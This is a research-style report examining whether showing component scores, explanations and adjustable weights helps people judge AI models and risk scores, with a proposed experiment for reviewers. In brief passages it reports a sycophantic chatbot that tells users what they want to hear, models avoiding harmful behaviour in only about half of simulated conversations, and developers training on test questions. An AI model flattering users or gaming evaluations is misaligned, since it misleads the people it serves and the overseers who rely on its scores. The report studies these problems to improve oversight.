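Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made the AI's flaw more visible in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model. The explanations were images that highlighted what the AI had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images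 showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

The University of Michigan reports that clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered this accuracy by over 11 points, or by about 9 when shown with explanations, while a normal model with explanations raised it by over 4. The explanations therefore recovered at best a small part of the loss, even though they exposed the fault. To use them, a clinician had to work out what the highlighted area meant, realise that it had nothing to do with the disease and then discount the prediction.

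A better AI can also make an explanation look useful when most of the improvement comes from the prediction alone. In one experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw AI predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw explanations. The second increase wasn't significant. Anyone comparing only the first and last figures would have credited the explanations with the gain from the predictions.

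Explanations did improve accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but all of the advice in that experiment was correct. Participants could have become more accurate just by following the advice more often, so the result can't show whether the explanations helped them judge it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes the wider evidence on AI assistance as mixed. It also cites an experiment in which most participants who saw a faulty explanation of a correct answer tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the answer.

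### Explanations when people and AI are equally good

If an AI is far more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by getting them to follow its advice. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by choosing questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions.

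Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time. In all three tasks, no type of explanation, even one written by a human, was significantly better than showing the confidence alone.

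This small average effect combined two larger, opposite ones. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, so those cases have much more weight in the average. If a display raised accuracy by 1 point on those and lowered it by 5 points on the rest, the two effects would almost cancel. Researchers who test a display for AI risk scores should therefore report results for wrong scores separately, especially if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

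When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5 points better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors in this task without help, and so learned to trust it less.

They also tried showing the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But people who doubted the AI's answer still had to find a better one, and accuracy didn't improve significantly overall.

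### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it is too much trouble. In many experiments, reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. A simple version of the argument is that someone will check a score if

$$c < p\,q\,L$$

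where $c$ is the cost of checking, $p$ is the chance that the score is wrong, $q$ is the chance that checking would reveal this and $L$ is the cost of missing the mistake.

Suppose one score in ten is wrong, a check finds half of the mistakes, and a missed mistake creates 20 hours of work for a reviewer. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than an hour. A reviewer will start checking if a display cuts the time from three hours to 30 minutes, but not if it only cuts it to two hours. Cutting the time from 30 minutes to 10 makes little difference because the reviewer was already checking. The same improvement in a display can therefore have a large effect in one setting and none in another.

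Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Showing the AI's route reduced overreliance, measured as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, on large mazes but not on small and medium ones. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a 50-by-50 maze. When the AI instead gave its route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", participants were no less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who had no explanation. The directions contained the same information but were much harder to check.

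Vasconcelos and colleagues then made mistakes nearly impossible to miss by coloring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The explanation in the maze task can prove the answer, because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall must be right. This isn't true of the apartment prices, where the contributions can add up correctly and the estimate can still be far off.

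The question for an AI score is which faults its contributions make cheap to find.

| Fault in an AI risk score | Can a reviewer find it from the contributions? |
|---|---|
| Someone added up the components wrongly | Yes, by adding them again |
| Someone entered 9 for a hacking test instead of 90 | Yes, if the value is visible and the test report is at hand |
| The weight for hacking is too low for a model that will run a bank's network | Only by thinking about how the bank will use the model |
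| The developer trained the model on the test questions | No |
| The evaluators ran the test without the tools the buyer will provide | No |

Contributions should help with the first two faults, which resemble the broken wall. The third resembles the surplus bathrooms, since the weight may suit most cases but not this one. For the faults in the last two rows, the contributions could look normal, and a reviewer reassured by them would be worse off than one who had never seen them. So contributions should appear with the component values and a link to each test's results and conditions, because a coloured bar chart alone gives reviewers almost nothing to check.

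### Would expert reviewers do better?

Safety boards arguably have little in common with online workers. Participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues took about 17 seconds per review and earned five cents for each correct answer, plus bonuses for high accuracy. Members of a safety board may have days to examine a model and much stronger reasons to get it right. The reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that they would check more. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) also notes earlier findings that expertise and subject knowledge can greatly affect whether people rely on AI appropriately.

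The medical experiments address part of the objection, because their participants were professionals working on problems from their own field, and explanations still didn't protect them from wrong advice. But the experiments were online surveys about hypothetical patients, so the clinicians couldn't order another test or ask a colleague, and their mistakes couldn't harm a patient.

Knowing about AI may not help either. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who weren't familiar with it at all. More familiar clinicians were also more confident but less accurate. The recommendations had an average accuracy of 0.667, almost twice what clinicians achieved alone, so ignoring them was usually a mistake. The link with familiarity is only a correlation,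 and the most familiar clinicians may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that reviewers who know AI well could be too quick to dismiss an accurate score.

Experts seem most likely to benefit from seeing the weights when their job is to examine the formula itself. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model whose general workings doctors could see. The doctors noticed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia, and suspected it had learned a misleading pattern. They could notice this without having to decide how to treat a patient at the same time.

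A safety board could divide the work in the same way. Before anyone used the score, specialists would examine the weights and look for combinations of results that the formula handles badly, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with bathrooms. For each new model, reviewers would record their own estimate before seeing the score, which would come with a warning if the model had one of those combinations. They would open the contributions only to check something. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend most of these steps for individual cases, but they haven't tested hiding the weights until a user asks for them. Reviewers who are already satisfied with a score might never open them.

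## Showing component scores to people who compare AI models

A search found no experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to see a composite score, its components or both, and then measured how good their decisions were. Such an experiment could settle whether components help people judge AI models. The nearest evidence comes from a large experiment on combining probabilities in a sales game, a few small studies of AI dashboards and risk reports, and a large experiment on warning labels for a chatbot.

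### Combining components without a total

Reviewers who get components without a composite have to combine the numbers themselves or ignore most of them. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, studied how people do this in a game where the laws of probability determine the right total. Each online participant played a supplier with two customers and could aim a promotion at one of them. The participant's pay depended on how many of the two customers bought something. This is one of the problems:

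| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the promotion | 10% | 5% |
| Increase from the promotion | 1 point | 5 points |
| Chance of buying with the promotion | 11% | 10% |

Promoting to A gives an average of 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16 sales, while promoting to B gives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. B is the better choice because the promotion increases B's chance of buying by more, even though A would be more likely to buy after a promotion.

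All 2,634 participants in the analysis saw numbers like these. A random half also saw the overall distribution, which is the chance of no sales, one sale or two sales under each choice. In this problem, the chance of at least one sale is about 15.5 per cent with A and 19 per cent with B.

People who didn't see the distribution relied on the numbers that stood out, and usually chose the customer with the larger increase. When the increases were equal, they strongly preferred the customer who was already more likely to buy, which makes the total less variable but doesn't raise the average. A rule that only compared the two customers' chances after the promotion predicted this group's more popular choice in about 87 per cent of the test problems. The same rule was right in about 73 per cent for people who saw the distribution, which shows that the overall figures changed how people chose.

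Showing people a total as well as its components didn't help them choose better. Both groups achieved almost the same number of sales, whether a sale was worth 30 or 100 units. But the game left little room for improvement. In 857 of the 1,873 problems the two choices had the same average, and in the others they could differ by at most a tenth of a sale. Showing the total might help more where a wrong choice matters more. Hong and colleagues also had no group that saw the distribution alone, so their experiment can't show how a total would do without its components.

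Choosing the larger improvement works in the sales game because average sales add up. It can fail when the outcome is a disaster that could happen in more than one way. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of causing a cyber incident and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of causing a biological one. The chance of at least one incident is 46 per cent. The developer can add only one of two safeguards, one that cuts the cyber risk by 5 points or one that cuts the biological risk by 6. The cyber safeguard lowers the total risk more, to 41.5 per cent rather than 42.4, even though its cut is smaller. A reviewer who sees only the components is unlikely to notice this.

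Most composite AI scores have no single correct total, because the total depends on the weights someone chose. When reviewers can't see the composite, each of them still has to weight the components, usually without writing the weights down.

Reviewers may also find the components as hard to interpret as the composite. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, from data scientists to policymakers, about how the city selects language models. Most couldn't tell what a benchmark score would mean for their own project. Even technical staff didn't know specific benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC. Some interviewees also said raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another might do the job equally well and fit the city's values better.

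If the interviewees predicted their own behavior correctly, readers could treat a table of nine benchmarks as nine separate rankings. But the interviewees only described what they would do, and nobody watched them choose with and without the scores. They also had little explanation of what the numbers meant, which a good display could provide.

### Two studies of AI dashboards

The Systemic Risk Index lets users open each risk to see the benchmarks behind it, with a sentence on what each one measures and a link to its source. For their survey, Emmerson and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of 21 people, let them explore the dashboard freely and asked them to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many chose 4 or 5 for some of these statements.

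| What participants said they understood or could do | Number out of 21 |
|---|---|
| What the score represents | 20 |
| Whether a higher score is better | 20 |
| Whether the dashboard is showing the average or the worst case | 17 |
| Find a score's source, method and limitations | 15 |
| How that choice can change what a ranking means | 14 |
| Tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
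| What the score does not represent | 10 |

At least ten people must have said they knew what the score represents without saying they knew what it leaves out. This is odd, because anyone who knows exactly what a score covers can work out what it doesn't. Perhaps they read a heading such as "cyber offence" and assumed the score covered everything under it. Only 12 agreed that the dashboard makes it clear that one overall score can't establish that an organisation is safe.

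All 13 statements were favourable to the dashboard, so a general tendency to agree would have inflated every count, but it wouldn't explain why some counts are twice as high as others. Those differences are probably the most useful result, because they suggest what to improve first in the display.

Fourteen people agreed that they understood how the capability weights are determined, but their answers don't show how many of them knew that users set the capability weight themselves by moving a slider. The survey also had no group that saw only the grades, so it can't show whether opening the benchmarks or moving the slider improved anyone's understanding.

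Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, watched people use their dashboard, which reorganises votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The data contain 135,634 votes on 53 models. About 30 per cent of the questions concern programming and AI development, so a model's overall rank depends heavily on what programmers want. The dashboard sorts the questions into categories and lets users pick the relevant categories, change their weights and read the questions.

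Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI used it in 45-minute interviews. Each had to choose one of ten models for a particular purpose, such as a tutoring chatbot, while thinking aloud. They spent much of their effort deciding what was relevant. One participant found subcategories unrelated to the task in a category that had seemed suitable. Another, choosing a model for mathematics lessons, left out topics too advanced for the students.

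Two participants used a button that doubles a category's weight. A third noticed that one model was bad at comparing decimals, decided that students could manage this without help, and gave the result less weight "in my head". The judgement may have been sensible, but colleagues can more easily question a weight that is shown on screen.

Some participants also considered sample size. One sensibly ignored a model's perfect record in mathematics education because it came from very few votes. Dividing data into many components produces some impressive results by chance. Suppose ten equally good models each get five votes in each of 53 categories. Each model has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five votes in a given category, so about 17 of the 530 results would be perfect scores. A display of components should therefore show how uncertain each score is, so that it doesn't draw attention to results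 produced by chance.

Reading the underlying questions helped less reliably. One participant gained confidence from seeing that the voters' judgements resembled their own, but, as with the predictions that Lu and Yin studied, agreement doesn't show whether both sides are making the same mistake.

The interviews by Jung and colleagues show that experienced users can use component scores sensibly when given a task and 45 minutes. But the study had no comparison group and none of the tasks had a known right answer, so it can't show whether the users chose better models than they would have from the overall ranking.

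### Risk reports and labels

Developers publish model cards to describe a model's uses and limitations. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 model cards and found that only 14 per cent mention risks. Of those, 96 per cent contain risk text copied from other cards. The researchers built RiskRAG, which drafts a risk report using the cards of similar models and a database of real incidents. The report groups risks by use, ranks them and suggests ways to reduce them. It has no overall score, so it resembles a display of components without a composite.

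In a preliminary study, 50 AI developers read a RiskRAG report on one language model and an ordinary model card on another, and 74 per cent preferred the RiskRAG report. On a five-point scale, they rated it about one point higher for covering a wide range of risks and for offering clear ways to reduce them. They also rated it higher for relevance to the task and ease of understanding, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

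In the main study, which was closer to a real comparison, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company task, such as transcribing speech for subtitles. They then read risk information on both models and a description of a real incident, such as a transcription system inventing violent language during pauses, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with RiskRAG reports and once with ordinary cards.

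Eighty-two per cent of the developers changed their choice after reading the RiskRAG reports, compared with 76 per cent after the ordinary cards. Among designers, the figures were 70 and 62 per cent. These differences amount to two developers and three designers. The high rate of switching in both conditions is more striking, and could be because everyone read about an incident, whichever report they got.

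Rao and colleagues conclude that RiskRAG encouraged more careful decisions, partly because people became less confident after reading its reports. Developers and media professionals lost confidence after reading the RiskRAG reports, but also after reading the ordinary cards. The extra loss with RiskRAG wasn't statistically significant in any of the three groups.

The explanations people gave for their choices are better evidence. Developers and designers wrote significantly better ones with RiskRAG, according to three of the researchers who scored them. However, the score averaged the number of risks the explanation mentioned, the number of remedies it proposed, and a rating of its argument. A report that lists more risks and remedies gives people more to repeat, so copying could raise part of the score. The rating of the argument also improved in both groups, which is harder to explain by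 copying.

These results don't show whether people chose the right model, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs with no right answer. That makes the drop in confidence hard to interpret. Losing confidence is an improvement when two models are equally good, since a confident preference for either is a mistake, but it might stop a buyer from rejecting a model that is clearly worse. Researchers would need to test both kinds of pair to find out whether a report makes people doubtful only when they should be.

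*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten language models treat people in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures of desirable or harmful behaviour. It presents the results to the public partly as "AI nutrition labels", with separate results for different areas of life. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1 per cent.

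Some of the components are clearly informative. GLM-5.2 comes ninth out of ten for desirable behaviour overall, but first on the benchmark for supporting creative work. A design studio might want to know that. (It might also remember that there are 26 benchmarks, so a generally weak model has many chances to come first on one of them.)

A panel of 19 outside experts judged whether some of the conversations were realistic and whether the automated verdicts on them were right. Their ratings help assess the accuracy of the numbers on the label, but neither the ratings nor the comparison with food shows whether a parent who reads the label would understand it or choose a safer chatbot.

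An experiment with 2,610 people gives some reason to doubt that showing component scores helps. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear, about a real personal conflict. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy. The notice made no detectable difference to what people thought of the chatbot. Both warnings lowered people's opinion of it in some respects, such as its objectivity, but had limited effect on how far they took its advice.

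This result fits those for jurors and cancer doctors, where better information changed beliefs much more than decisions. It may not apply to people comparing models before choosing one, because it comes from people who were warned about one trait in the middle of a conversation rather than shown component scores.

### Who chooses the weights

Adjustable weights show which conclusions depend on value judgements, which neither a fixed composite nor a bare list of components does. The Systemic Risk Index dashboard lets users weight capability but not the four risks, though anyone can use the published scores to work out the effect of other weights. Higher scores are safer. In the last two columns, one risk has a weight of 40 per cent and the other three have 20 per cent each.

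| | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Equal weights | More weight on cyber offence | More weight on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 55.9 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 57.0 |

The order of these two developers depends on which risks the reviewer cares about most. By contrast, Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI on all four risks, so no choice of category weights can put OpenAI ahead. A board that disagrees about weights could therefore limit its debate to the first pair.

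Weights can also matter when nobody thinks of them as expressing values. ImpactBench ranks GPT-5.6 Luna second at avoiding harmful behaviour if every conversation counts equally, but fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, if every benchmark does. The ranking for desirable behaviour is the same either way. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish both sets of results, so readers can see how much each ranking depends on this technical choice.

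The main worry about adjustable weights is that people will choose them to favour a conclusion they already hold. It takes very little to do so. For models A and B from the first example in this report, the difference between their composite risks is

$$\text{B} - \text{A} = 30 \times (\text{weight on cyber} - \text{weight on autonomy})$$

A reviewer who prefers B can put it ahead by giving autonomy slightly more weight than cyber, and could easily find a respectable reason for doing so. This needn't be dishonest, because a reviewer who expects B to be safer may feel that the weights are wrong until B comes out ahead, and then stop adjusting them.

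*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a study in which people saw prototype labels for AI models, with weights that users could change to reflect their priorities. One interviewee imagined knowing what the boss wanted, setting the weights to match and then presenting the resulting label. The paper presents this as a benefit because it could help developers meet their managers' expectations.

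Adjustable weights are useful if the boss has decided that energy use matters more than accuracy, because the feature is meant for setting such priorities. But if the boss has already chosen a model and wants weights that favor it, the finished label would look the same as in the first case, and it would make that choice seem like the result of a measurement.

Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. Their interviews don't show how common this is. One participant had thought Claude Opus was the best model, but Gemini Pro did better in the categories they selected, so the dashboard doesn't always confirm what users already think. Another participant's results matched their expectations, which could mean that the expectations were right or that they influenced which categories the participant selected. The concern is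 plausible, but the only evidence for it is one interviewee's remark and a warning from researchers.

A simple precaution is to choose the weights before looking at the scores. One of Jung's participants described first listing the capabilities a team needs and setting priorities, then showing colleagues the resulting ranking. The dashboard doesn't prevent people from working in the opposite order. A stricter version could hide the models' names until the reviewer has chosen the weights, record those weights, and show the ranking under equal weights beside the reviewer's own.

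More sliders also make it easier for people to get the ranking they want. Although OpenAI trails Anthropic on all four risks, it does better on five of the benchmarks that count towards them, including HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. With a slider for every benchmark, a reviewer could rank OpenAI first. Letting users weight a few broad categories seems a reasonable compromise if they can still inspect the benchmarks in each category.

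### The missing experiment

A direct test would give reviewers pairs of real AI models and a description of how a customer plans to use them. The reviewers would approve one model, reject both, or ask for another test. They would also estimate each model's chance of failing at a task in those conditions. The researchers would already have run that task many times and hidden the results from the reviewers.

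For each case to have a right answer, the instructions would have to include a limit, such as no more than 5 failures in 100 attempts. Otherwise, a cautious reviewer and a careless one might make the same choice, or two careful reviewers might disagree only about how much risk is acceptable.

The experiment needs five groups. All would get the same background file on each model, and they would differ only in the scores:

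- no score
- the composite alone
- the components alone
- the composite with its components
- the composite with its components and adjustable weights

Comparing the second and fourth groups would show the effect of adding components to a composite. Comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of adding a composite to components, which is the question Hong and colleagues asked about sales. The group without a score matters because all the displays might be worse than showing no score.

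The choice of cases would largely determine what the experiment could find. Showing components could only distract people if the composite always pointed to the better model, while any display that made people distrust the composite would seem to help if it never did. Most cases should therefore be ordinary, with some of each of the following.

| Case | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The composites tie, but one model is much worse at what the customer needs | Whether people find the relevant component |
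| One model has an alarming score for something the customer will never use | Whether people follow the most striking number |
| Someone has entered 9 instead of 90 for one component | Whether people check the values against the file |
| A model has outgrown the tests, with a notice for half of the participants | Whether people trust the score less, and whether they need a warning to do so |
| The file describes a failure that the score already includes | Whether people count it twice |

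The results for these cases should appear separately, because an average could hide opposite effects, as it did in the experiment on beer reviews.

The participants should be people who do this work, such as regulators, safety staff at AI companies and officials who buy software. There are few of them, so the size of the study matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 per cent correct, researchers would need about 356 independent decisions in each group, or 18 people per group if each judged 20 pairs. But one person's decisions tend to be correlated, and even a weak correlation of 0.05 would raise the requirement to about 35 people per group, or 175 in total.

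Putting the same people in several groups would reduce that number, as Rao and colleagues did by giving everyone both kinds of report. That would be risky here because reviewers who had learned which components matter could apply that knowledge to cases that show only a composite, much as people seemed to do in the pilot with apartment prices.

The researchers could test the worry about weights at the same time. In the group with adjustable weights, they could tell a random half that their organisation already has a contract for one of the two models. Half of each subgroup would set their weights before seeing any scores, and the other half afterwards. If the contract shifted the weights only among people who had already seen the scores, this would be good evidence that they were steering towards a result and that setting the weights first prevents it. Splitting the group into four would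 require many more people, so this part might have to begin with members of the public.

The main outcome should be the share of correct decisions, compared with the share an ideal reviewer could get right with the same information. The probability estimates would show whether people understood the size of the risk, even when both models were on the same side of the limit. Researchers should also record how often people followed a faulty score, how often they rejected a sound one, and whether they asked for another test when the existing results weren't enough to answer the question.

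Comprehension questions, such as whether a good CBRN grade means that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, should come last, so that participants don't learn from them what to look for. Asking participants how well they think they understand the score would still let researchers check whether those who feel sure of its meaning make better decisions.

Even this experiment would only measure how well people predict the results of another test, because serious harm is too rare to serve as the outcome. The hidden task should therefore resemble the customer's real use as closely as possible, with the same tools and the same kind of requests. If it were a public benchmark, reviewers could do well by learning which benchmarks have correlated scores, without learning anything about the danger of approving the model.
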